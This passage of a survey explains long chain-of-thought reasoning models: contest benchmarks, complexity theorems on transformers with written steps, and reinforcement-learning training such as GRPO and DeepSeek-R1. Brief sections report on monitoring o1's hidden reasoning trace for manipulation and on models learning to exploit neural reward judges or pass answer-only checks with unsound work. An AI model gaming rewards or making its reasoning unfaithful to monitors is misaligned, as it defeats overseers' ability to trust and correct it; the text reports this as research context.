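# Long chain-of-thought reasoning in language models: olympiad mathematics and hard programming

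## Chains of thought, reasoning models and the contests that test them

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly computing which piece is likely to come next and adding one. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, usually by rewarding successful attempts at problems, to write out long working before it commits to an answer. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a reasoning model called o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that its earlier model GPT-4o averaged 1.8 out of 15 on a hard American high-school mathematics exam. In 2026 reasoning models reached perfect scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they have made similar gains in competitive programming.

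### Tokens, prediction and sampling

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word or a long number may take several. How text is split can matter. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) put spaces between the digits when they tested language models on addition in *Show Your Work*, so that each digit would be a separate token.

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. The model then adds that token to the text and computes new probabilities for the next one.

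The model learns these probabilities from text alone. Each token in a document is the correct prediction given the tokens before it, so nobody has to label anything (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). A model with only this training is a base model. It may continue a mathematics problem with a solution or with another problem, because its training text contains both.

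Because of sampling, a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a score means little without the number of attempts allowed. Pass@1 is accuracy on a single attempt, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, ten attempts give 0.65 and 64 attempts give 0.999. The formula applies to a single problem, not to an average over a whole test. For example, a model that always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine has a pass@1 and a pass@64 of 10%. Pass@k also doesn't specify how the correct attempt is identified. A majority vote over 64 attempts, which OpenAI used for some of o1's results, produces a single answer that can be wrong even when several attempts were right.

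### The same problem with and without steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. They first showed the model a solved problem about tennis balls. The model answered 27 when this example contained only its answer. When the example also contained its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

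The difference is how much the model has to compute before it writes the answer. A transformer, the network design behind current language models, runs a fixed number of layers for each token. To answer immediately, it has to do both the subtraction and the addition in the layers that run before the answer. If it writes out the working, the 3 is already in the text when it gets to the addition, and only 3 + 6 remains. Wei and colleagues called such intermediate text a chain of thought, and it is also known as a reasoning trace.

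### From scratchpads to o1

Nye and colleagues had published the idea a month earlier under the name "scratchpad". They trained models on addition problems worked out digit by digit, with the carries written down. For 29 + 57, the model wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. The training problems used numbers of one to eight digits. On numbers of nine and ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while models with one improved with size.

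The same researchers had models predict the output of small Python programs by writing down the value of each variable after every line. After fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), this raised accuracy on artificial programs from 20% to 41.5%. The method needed enough examples, though. With only 374 human-written tasks to learn from, the model that traced the program got 5% right, while the one that answered directly got 10%.

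Wei and colleagues avoided the extra training by putting eight solved problems, with their working, into the prompt (the text a user gives the model). On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of OpenAI's largest GPT model and Google's largest PaLM model. The gain appeared only once models reached around 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical working and did worse than when they answered directly. On one-step problems, accuracy rose very little or fell.

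The researchers also tested simpler explanations for the gain. Models that wrote a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed did no better than models that answered directly, so extra tokens alone were not enough. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either, which counts against the idea that the worked examples merely activate relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation helped on problems of one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K, where much of the difficulty is translating the story into an equation.

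Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that the examples were unnecessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised accuracy on tests of arithmetic, symbol manipulation and logic, so the models could evidently already reason this way. Long problems remained difficult. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates scratchpads from ordinary chains of thought because a scratchpad deliberately stores values for reuse. It notes that the workspace grows with the computation and can become hard to use reliably.

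OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs, to make o1 work through problems at length without being prompted to. The company said o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and switch approach when one was failing. Its accuracy rose with more of this training and with more test-time compute, the computation spent on answering a question. On the exam where GPT-4o had averaged 1.8, o1 averaged 11.1 with one attempt at each problem. OpenAI has since deprecated o1 in favour of later models.

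### The trace that o1's users could not see

With earlier prompting methods, users could read the model's reasoning. OpenAI withheld o1's raw chain of thought and showed a model-generated summary instead, mainly justifying this by the need to monitor the model. If the chain of thought is legible and faithful to how the model reaches its answers, staff can search it for signs of problems such as the model manipulating the user. For that to work, the model must be free to write anything there, so OpenAI ruled out training the chain of thought to follow its policies or to please users. Without such training, the chain of thought may contain things the company does not want the public to see, so OpenAI hid it.

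OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage, without elaborating. The competitive concern was probably that a rival could train its own model on the traces, a practice known as distillation. The company admitted that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and it tried to partly make up for them by training o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. But a user with a wrong answer still could not look for the faulty step, and outside researchers could not check whether the trace was as faithful as the monitoring argument requires.

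### How the contests judge an answer

Contests suit the testing of these models because the problems are hard, new each year, and come with human results for comparison. What a score shows depends on what a contestant has to hand in. Suppose the question is the sum of the first 30 odd numbers. Someone who tries 1, then 1 + 3, then 1 + 3 + 5 gets 1, 4 and 9, guesses that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and answers 900. A judge who checks only the final answer gives full marks. A judge who runs programs wants code that works for any n, and a loop that adds the numbers one by one will pass for small n and run out of time when n is a billion billion. A judge who grades proofs gives little for the pattern and wants to know why it never breaks. (The next odd number, 2n + 1, is exactly the gap between n² and (n + 1)².)

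The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the source of the GPT-4o and o1 scores above, is a final-answer contest. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) invites the top scorers from its two easier contests and gives them three hours for 15 questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. A blind guess succeeds one time in a thousand, and a computer can mark the answers instantly, but this marking does not check the reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had ended in a correct answer on GSM8K and found that two had reached it by coincidence. Correct working can also be followed by a wrong answer. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) prints a model's solution to a problem about planting flowers in which the last step correctly works out 10 ÷ 2 = 5 but the final answer is given as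 6.

The best AIME students go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where they have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six problems. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), for national teams of up to six school students, has the same format. In both, each problem is scored from 0 to 7, with partial credit possible for incomplete solutions, so the maximum is 42. About half of the IMO's more than 600 contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. Only a few score 42, and in some years nobody does.

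Marking a proof takes experts. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), team leaders and the host's coordinators assess each script independently against an agreed marking scheme, then agree on a whole-number score, and the jury rules on any disagreement they cannot resolve. The reliability of an AI developer's claim about olympiad proofs therefore depends on the quality of its graders. Alternatively, a program can check a proof step by step if it is written in a formal language such as Lean.

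In programming contests, a computer runs each submission on test inputs, under limits on time and memory, and checks the output. This is stricter than checking a final answer, because one program has to be right on many inputs, but it doesn't prove the program correct, since a faulty program passes if no test triggers the fault.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), also for school students, sets three tasks on each of two days, with five hours a day and 100 points a task. Each task is divided into subtasks, and a program's score on a subtask is normally its score on the worst test case. A contestant's score for the task is the sum of their best results on each subtask, even if those come from different submissions. For example, a contestant whose first program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks, and whose second earns 0 and 40, finishes with 70. Contestants see their subtask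 scores after each attempt and may submit up to 50 times per task. That limit makes a large difference to a system that can generate thousands of attempts. A system OpenAI built from o1 scored 213 points under the 2024 contest's rules and 362 when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem.

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours. Judges accept or reject each program, with no partial credit. Teams rank first by problems solved and then by lowest total time, which includes 20 penalty minutes for most rejected attempts at problems they later solve.

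Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, gives each participant a rating. *Open Codeforces Rating System*, by the site's founder, Mike Mirzayanov (2015), describes the rating system as the Elo system from chess extended to many players. If one participant's rating is d points above another's, the higher-rated participant's chance of finishing ahead is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), or about 0.75 for a gap of 200 and 0.9 for a gap of 400. By this formula, o1, rated 1,673, should finish ahead of GPT-4o, rated 808, about 99 times in 100. The system calculates each participant's expected place before a contest, and those who do better gain points while the others lose them. Ratings are relative to the people who compete, however, and OpenAI got the ratings for o1 and GPT-4o from contests it simulated itself.

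### What would count as systematic reasoning

A high score shows that a model got those problems right. Systematic reasoning is a stronger property, which requires a model to apply a valid procedure correctly regardless of the problem's size, wording or familiarity. This definition concerns a model's behaviour, not its inner workings, and a model may meet it for addition but not for geometry.

The easiest way to test whether a model has learned a general method is to give it larger problems, since the method for adding eight-digit numbers also works for eighty-digit ones. The scratchpad result of Nye and colleagues is some evidence that models can learn one, because theirs coped with additions longer than those in their training, though only by two digits. A collapse just beyond the training sizes would be evidence against it. A gentle decline is harder to interpret, because people who know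 the right method also make more mistakes in longer sums, so one has to check the working. Wei and colleagues did this for 50 chains of thought that ended in a wrong answer. In 46% of them the fault was minor, such as a calculation error or one missing step, which is compatible with a sound procedure carried out carelessly. The other 54% showed a misunderstanding of the problem or a loss of coherence, which careless execution alone would not explain.

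To check whether a model depends on a problem's wording, a tester changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant sentence. If accuracy drops, the model was relying on surface features of the original.

Familiarity is the hardest to control, because training text may include old contest papers and their solutions. Amjad and colleagues count this problem, known as contamination, among the reasons benchmark scores can be a poor measure of reasoning. New contests give some protection. The IMO wants problems that no other competition has used, and the ISC, the committee that selects IOI tasks, treats a standard solution as a strong reason to reject a task. Once the contest is over and the solutions are public, the same score from a later model is weaker evidence.

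Amjad and colleagues raise the more basic objection that next-token prediction favours text that is plausible from one step to the next over derivations that are valid as a whole. This objection applies most strongly to base models. Training that rewards a correct result judges the whole attempt, but a model can still earn the reward with unsound working if only the final answer is checked.

The IOI's rules on cheating forbid contestants to extract the hidden test data and fit a program to it. The organisers treat a program as fitted if it would solve significantly fewer cases on equivalent data. By the same standard, a model that solves a published problem but fails an equivalent new one has not shown that it has learned the method.

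## Why writing out steps lets a transformer solve harder problems

Each layer of a transformer draws on all the earlier tokens at once, so the model can do many computations in parallel. But when each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, the steps have to happen in successive layers, and the number of layers is fixed however long the prompt is. This limits how many such steps a transformer can do if it answers immediately. Writing out the steps gets around the limit because each new token gets its own pass through all the layers and can use the results already written.

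### Five cups and a list of swaps

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 4. A model that writes the row after each swap produces BACDE, BCADE and DCABE, and can read off that A is now third. Each row depends only on the previous row and one swap, so the work per row stays the same however many swaps there are, and a longer sequence of swaps requires more text but not a deeper model.

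Without the written rows, the model has to work out the combined effect of all the swaps inside its layers. It can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on in parallel, then combine the results in pairs, which handles 8 swaps in three rounds and 1,024 in ten. But a longer list needs more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed. A deeper model is one remedy. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) describes a task that a transformer of constant depth can solve only by writing a chain of n tokens, but that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of n can solve without a chain.

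Versions of the puzzle with fewer cups have shortcuts. With two cups, the order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, so a transformer can find it by counting the swaps in parallel. Shallow methods also exist for three and four cups, but nobody knows one for five.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing. Models that wrote out the intermediate arrangements did far better, but they had also seen more information in training. To test whether that information alone explained the gain, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements without feeding them back in as input. These did worse than the models that wrote out the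 steps, especially when they had few layers, so the extra computation mattered as well as the extra information.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how many rearrangements a model could track in a single pass through its layers, on a similar task and again with no written steps. Models with two layers tracked about 8, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110.

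### The theorems

Proofs about this limit compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, each with any number of inputs. The number of gates can grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. In the class NC¹, gates have at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of n. Such a circuit can combine swaps in pairs, so the cup problem is in NC¹.

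William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had already shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, if the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. David Barrington had proved in 1986 that every problem in NC¹ reduces to combining a sequence of rearrangements of five items. So if TC⁰ circuits could combine any number of these rearrangements, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most specialists believe the two classes are different, but nobody had proved it when these papers appeared.

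*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a transformer cannot evaluate long arithmetic expressions or solve large systems of linear equations in one go, but a small one can do both if it writes out the working. The proof assumes TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ and does all arithmetic modulo a prime, so that there are finitely many numbers. For any depth L and any polynomial Q, there is a length n at which no transformer with L layers and at most Q(n) numbers per token gets every expression right. If the transformer writes out one operation at a time, five layers and a fixed number of numbers per token are enough at every length. For equations, four layers are enough if it eliminates one variable at a time.

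The same researchers considered dynamic programming, which solves a problem by filling in a table of smaller problems, each from entries already in the table. An example is edit distance, the lowest cost of turning one string into another by inserting, deleting and replacing characters. They proved that a transformer of constant size can write out the table and then the answer if the table has polynomially many entries, each entry depends on a fixed number of others, and the functions involved are simple enough. In their proof, each entry is fed back to the transformer as a list of numbers instead of ordinary tokens. Checking whether a string obeys the rules of a grammar is also a dynamic programming problem. Again assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can do this for certain grammars without writing out the table.

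Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much each additional step is worth. Write CoT(t(n)) for the problems that a transformer can solve with t(n) steps. They proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n),

where TIME and SPACE stand for the problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, can solve within that amount of time or memory. Everything in CoT(t(n)) also takes a Turing machine at most about t(n)² + n² time, ignoring logarithmic factors. A number of steps proportional to n is enough to simulate any machine with a fixed number of internal states, and the cups are such a machine, with 120 possible rows. With polynomially many steps, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. So a chain of polynomial length makes a transformer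 as capable as an ordinary algorithm of polynomial running time, and no more. The left-hand inclusion relies on two slight changes to the standard architecture.

Li and colleagues gave the most concrete construction. If a circuit with T gates solves a problem, a transformer of constant depth can solve it in about T steps by computing one gate per step. The encoding of each position in the text contains the type of the next gate and the location of its two inputs. Attention, the mechanism that lets a token draw on earlier ones, fetches those two values, and the rest of the layer computes the result. The model then writes down the result for later gates to use. Because the circuit is built into the model, inputs of a different length may need a different model.

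This construction works even when the model's internal numbers have constant precision, as they do in practice. Li and colleagues showed that without a chain, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates. Circuits in AC⁰ provably cannot tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, so the benefit of a chain in this setting does not depend on any conjecture.

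### Are the conjectures still open?

The other impossibility results assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which is unproven. If they turned out to be equal, some shallow circuit of polynomial size could track the cups through any number of swaps, and the limits that Feng and colleagues proved would no longer follow. The results on what a transformer can do with a chain of thought would still hold.

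Whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ was still an open question in June 2026, when *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) described proving super-polynomial lower bounds against TC⁰ as a central open problem. That autumn, after the paper appeared, AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory. *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two complexity theorists, lists a proof by OpenAI that randomness adds nothing to computations with logarithmic memory. In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, which, as the same blog's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers, not circuits of logic gates. Neither of these results settles whether TC⁰ equals NC¹.

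### How long the chain has to be

Li and colleagues showed that a chain whose length grows only with log n doesn't let a transformer solve problems outside the classes above. There are 2^T possible chains of T binary tokens, which is polynomial in n when T is about log n. A shallow circuit can therefore try every possible chain in parallel and pick the consistent one.

Lower bounds for specific problems are rarer, as *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved several without relying on unproven conjectures. Their results apply to a simplified transformer in which each attention head looks only at the position with the highest score. The chain must grow at least in proportion to N to decide whether N bits contain an odd number of ones, compute the middle digit of the product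 of two N-digit binary numbers, or find the median of N numbers. To decide whether one point in a directed graph can be reached from another, it must grow at least in proportion to the number of edges times the logarithm of the number of points.

The proof shows that when the chain is much shorter than the input, part of the input can be fixed so that the model's answer no longer depends on the rest. This can't happen if the model correctly determines whether the number of 1s is odd or even, because flipping any free bit changes the correct answer.

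These bounds are nearly the best possible. For multiplication, the researchers found a chain of about N log N steps, far shorter than the roughly N² steps of the school method. Models they trained on the odd-or-even problem still succeeded when writing only every third running result. But the researchers proved that a chain consisting only of dots would have to be longer than any polynomial in N, which fits the experiments of Wei and colleagues, in which dots failed. It is still unknown whether ordinary attention, which blends many positions, would allow much shorter chains that a model can also learn.

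### One long chain against many short ones

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) constructs problems in which many short chains, which are attractive because a model can write them at the same time, are a very poor substitute for one long chain. The model gets the edges of a graph made of two separate pieces and has to say which of two points lies in the same piece as a starting point. The paper assumes that TC⁰ does not contain every problem solvable with logarithmic memory, which would follow from TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. It then proves that a single chain of polynomial length can always solve the problem, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than a coin toss. Voting helps so little because it adds only one gate to the shallow circuits that compute the short chains, so the combined circuit is still shallow.

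One analysis of chains longer than a constant uses a simplified model that explores a graph by looking up one point's neighbours at a time. If each piece of the graph is a path of length 20, 19 look-ups always give the answer, and with 9 or fewer an attempt is right exactly half the time.

The harder graphs have a series of d junctions. From each junction, a short route of length l and a long one of length 2l both lead to the next. A chain with slightly more than 2ld look-ups almost always succeeds. An average route has length 1.5ld, so a chain with clearly fewer look-ups than that has to guess the short route at well over half of the junctions. The probability of this falls exponentially as d grows, so the number of such chains needed for a reliable majority vote grows exponentially.

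The researchers found a similar trade-off in a small transformer trained on these graphs and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. Over part of the range, a small cut in the length of attempts had to be offset by a large increase in their number. But the researchers designed the graphs to produce this effect. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) found in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* that on olympiad proofs, the value of a longer attempt depends on the model.

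### What trained models do

All of these theorems are about whether suitable weights exist. Training might not find them, and a trained model might not use the steps it writes.

Models often learn the right steps when their training data contain them. Feng and colleagues gave small transformers a million worked examples for each of four tasks: arithmetic, equations, edit distance and finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Three-layer models became almost perfect, while models that had to answer directly, including some deeper ones, mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. A model trained on expressions with up to 15 operators still did well on expressions with 16 to 18, which is slight evidence that it had learned the procedure.

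Failure without a chain doesn't prove that a problem needs one, though. Some kinds of transformer can in principle solve the odd-or-even problem directly, but as Amiri and colleagues point out, models trained in practice fail at it on long inputs. Similarly, when He and colleagues tested a version of their task that has a shallow shortcut, models without a chain got only a quarter of the long sequences right. Training can also fail to find a shorter chain. In their five-object task, models that skipped any of the intermediate results did no better than chance, even though four layers can combine about 30 rearrangements in one pass.

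He and colleagues also tested whether models depend on what they have written. Their small models solved the five-object task at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Further training with rewards for the final answer alone didn't change this.

They then described the task in words to Qwen3, a family of open models, as a series of rotations of an object, with a table in the prompt showing the effect of each one. Without a chain of thought, no model got more than 3% right. With one, the largest got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight. The researchers take this as support for their theory, but a lack of depth is unlikely to be why the models failed on four rotations, since a two-layer transformer trained for the task could follow eight. The models also did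 just as badly without a chain on versions that have a shallow shortcut. Four look-ups in the table would have been enough for four rotations, yet a chain only started to help at 512 tokens, so Qwen3 had evidently not learned the short procedure that the theorems prove exists. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) argues that even weights close to the ideal ones would not be perfect, because small deviations add up over long tasks.

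He et al. replaced the finished chains of thought of Qwen3-32B and three smaller reasoning models with filler, then made the models answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 percentage points.

The chain usually contains the answer, which explains part of this loss. When the researchers kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's chains on the 2024 AIME, the model got 33% right, and the answer already appeared in 38% of those halves. Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, presumably because the model could still find the sentence that stated the result. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain. So these models reach most of their answers while writing the chain, not in the final pass. But because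 the final pass mainly has to copy a result, editing a finished chain can't show which earlier sentences the model needed to reach that result, or whether those sentences describe how it did so.

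## Training a model to reason at length

Wei and colleagues got chains of thought by prompting for them, and the chains were a few sentences long. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens unprompted, because their developers put them through a training loop:

1. Pick a problem whose answer a program can check.
2. Have the model write several attempts at it. Because of sampling, they differ.
3. Check each attempt, by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running its code on test cases.
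4. Give each attempt a reward, usually 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

The adjusted model writes the attempts for the next round. This loop is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Nobody has to write solutions or grade the reasoning, so developers can run the loop on very large sets of problems.

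### From STaR to o1

Eric Zelikman and colleagues published an early version of this loop, STaR (the Self-Taught Reasoner), in 2022. They showed a model a few worked examples and had it write out reasoning for a large set of questions. They fine-tuned the model on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, then repeated the process with the improved model. Questions the model got wrong added no training data, so the researchers gave it the right answers to these as hints. The model wrote reasoning that led to each answer, and they trained it on this reasoning with the hint removed. STaR discarded failed attempts, whereas the loop above also uses them to train the model on what to write less often.

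OpenAI disclosed very little about how it trained o1. In its announcement, it mentioned a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" and described the training as highly data-efficient, but it did not name the algorithm, describe the training problems or the reward, or identify the model that o1 started from.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave a much fuller account four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A version published in *Nature* that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes two models, R1-Zero and R1.

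The researchers trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3 Base. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on human solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. A fixed prompt instructed the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to getting a correct result and to using the markers. A program checked mathematics answers against the known ones and ran code on test cases. The researchers avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning, because models tend to find ways to exploit such judges during long training.

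Each training step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a vote among 16 attempts reached 86.7%. The attempts also grew steadily longer. The researchers stopped any attempt at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, and when they then doubled the cap, accuracy and length both jumped.

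R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of traces in a conversational style. It then applied reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for the proportion of words in the right language. Next it had the model write many solutions, kept the best, and fine-tuned again on these and on material unrelated to reasoning, about 800,000 samples in all according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1. The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Only the final 400 steps used reward models trained on preferences, because using them for longer risked teaching R1 to exploit them.

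| | R1-Zero | R1 after first fine-tuning | after first reinforcement learning | after second fine-tuning | final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general instructions | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

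R1 is far better than R1-Zero at following instructions and at programming contests, but only slightly better on the AIME and clearly worse on the Chinese olympiad. The human-style traces were evidently not what made these models good at mathematics.

### One GRPO update, worked through

The update in step 5 uses a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek's researchers had introduced in 2024. An older method, PPO, needs a second network to estimate how well an attempt should have gone. GRPO instead compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If the G attempts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, attempt i gets the score, or advantage,

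A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the scores add up to zero. If only one attempt had been correct, it would have scored +2.65, and the seven failures −0.38 each. With seven correct, each success gets +0.38 and the single failure −2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round.

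The training then changes the parameters to maximise

(1/G) Σ_i [ min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL ].

ρ_i is the probability of attempt i under the changed model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, so it starts at 1. The sum grows when a correct attempt becomes more likely, and also when a wrong one becomes less likely, because its score is negative. The clip limits how much one update can gain from these changes. With ε = 0.2, the term for a correct attempt in the example stops growing at 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. Guo and colleagues set ε to 10 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, because a low value cut off learning for many tokens. D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily this drift is penalized. DeepSeek used a β of only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

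*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which the ratio applies to each token separately, but all tokens in an attempt share one score. If a correct attempt includes a false start and a recovery, the update makes both more likely.

### Why the traces grow

R1-Zero's reward has no term for length. But suppose that in the group of eight, the two correct attempts are 3,000 tokens long and the six wrong ones are 1,500. The update makes the long attempts more likely, along with the behaviors that made them long, such as checking a result or trying another method. Attempts in the next group will then be a little longer on average. This continues for as long as longer attempts succeed more often. There is some reason to expect that they will on problems with many dependent steps, because a transformer can do only a limited amount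 of computation per token.

The cap on the length of attempts works against this, because an attempt that hits the cap before giving an answer earns nothing. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compares 20 released models with their starting models, all of which already wrote long traces. Training moved the length toward whatever earned the most reward within the cap. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, a model called ProRL v2 learned to finish its working within the cap. Polaris-1.7B, trained with a longer cap, learned to write so much that it finished less often than its starting model, even at its own cap. By contrast, in a model that had originally given short answers, the share of attempts finishing within 2,000 tokens fell from 98% to 65%.

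### How later methods shorten them

Long traces are expensive and slow, and beyond some point they can also lower accuracy, but cutting them off does not work well. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 got 24.2% on the 2025 AIME with traces averaging about 15,000 tokens. Truncating its thinking at 8,000 tokens lowered the score to 17.5%, and truncating at 4,000 lowered it to 11.7%.

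Most methods instead subtract a penalty for length from the reward. Hu and colleagues point out that with GRPO, this can punish correct attempts. In a group with six short correct attempts, one long correct attempt and one wrong one, a penalty that cuts the long attempt's reward from 1 to 0.6 makes the mean reward 0.825. The long attempt is below the mean, so it gets a negative score, and the model learns to avoid a solution that worked.

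SmartThinker avoids this by choosing the largest penalty for each group that leaves no correct attempt with a negative score. In the example, the long attempt's reward would be 0.857, exactly the mean, and its score would be zero. The method also estimates the best length for each problem and penalises only correct attempts that exceed it. It assumes that the lengths of all attempts follow a bell curve with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of the correct attempts another with μ₂ and σ₂. If σ₁ is greater than σ₂, accuracy peaks at the length

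(σ₁²μ₂ − σ₂²μ₁) / (σ₁² − σ₂²).

For example, suppose attempts average 5,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and correct ones average 4,000 with a standard deviation of 1,500. The formula then gives about 2,700 tokens. If the correct attempts average 6,000 instead, it gives about 7,300, so the method does not shorten long traces on a hard problem. These estimates come from a handful of attempts, and the researchers admit that the bell curves are an idealisation, but traces became up to 52.6% shorter while accuracy rose.

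To find which part of a reasoning trace could be removed, Jiang and colleagues split the traces of a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 at points where the model was very uncertain about the next token, often at words such as "wait" or "maybe". Dropping the last segment saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%. Dropping the last four saved 67.4% but lowered accuracy by 8.6 points.

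Their training method therefore compares each correct attempt with the shortest correct one in its group and lowers the score only of uncertain tokens beyond that length. Across four mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces fell from an average of 6,467 tokens to 3,048, and its accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7%. A method that penalised all tokens alike produced traces of about the same length but reached only 62.9% accuracy.

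### Does the training add anything the base model lacked?

Guo and colleagues concluded that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable check and enough computation bring it out. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a strong form of this idea, that training only makes a model more likely to do what it could already do. If so, the base model should catch up when both models get many attempts. If training teaches new methods instead, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts they get.

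Researchers compared trained models with the models they came from on mathematics, programming and problems with images, sampling up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the starting models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. In a controlled run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

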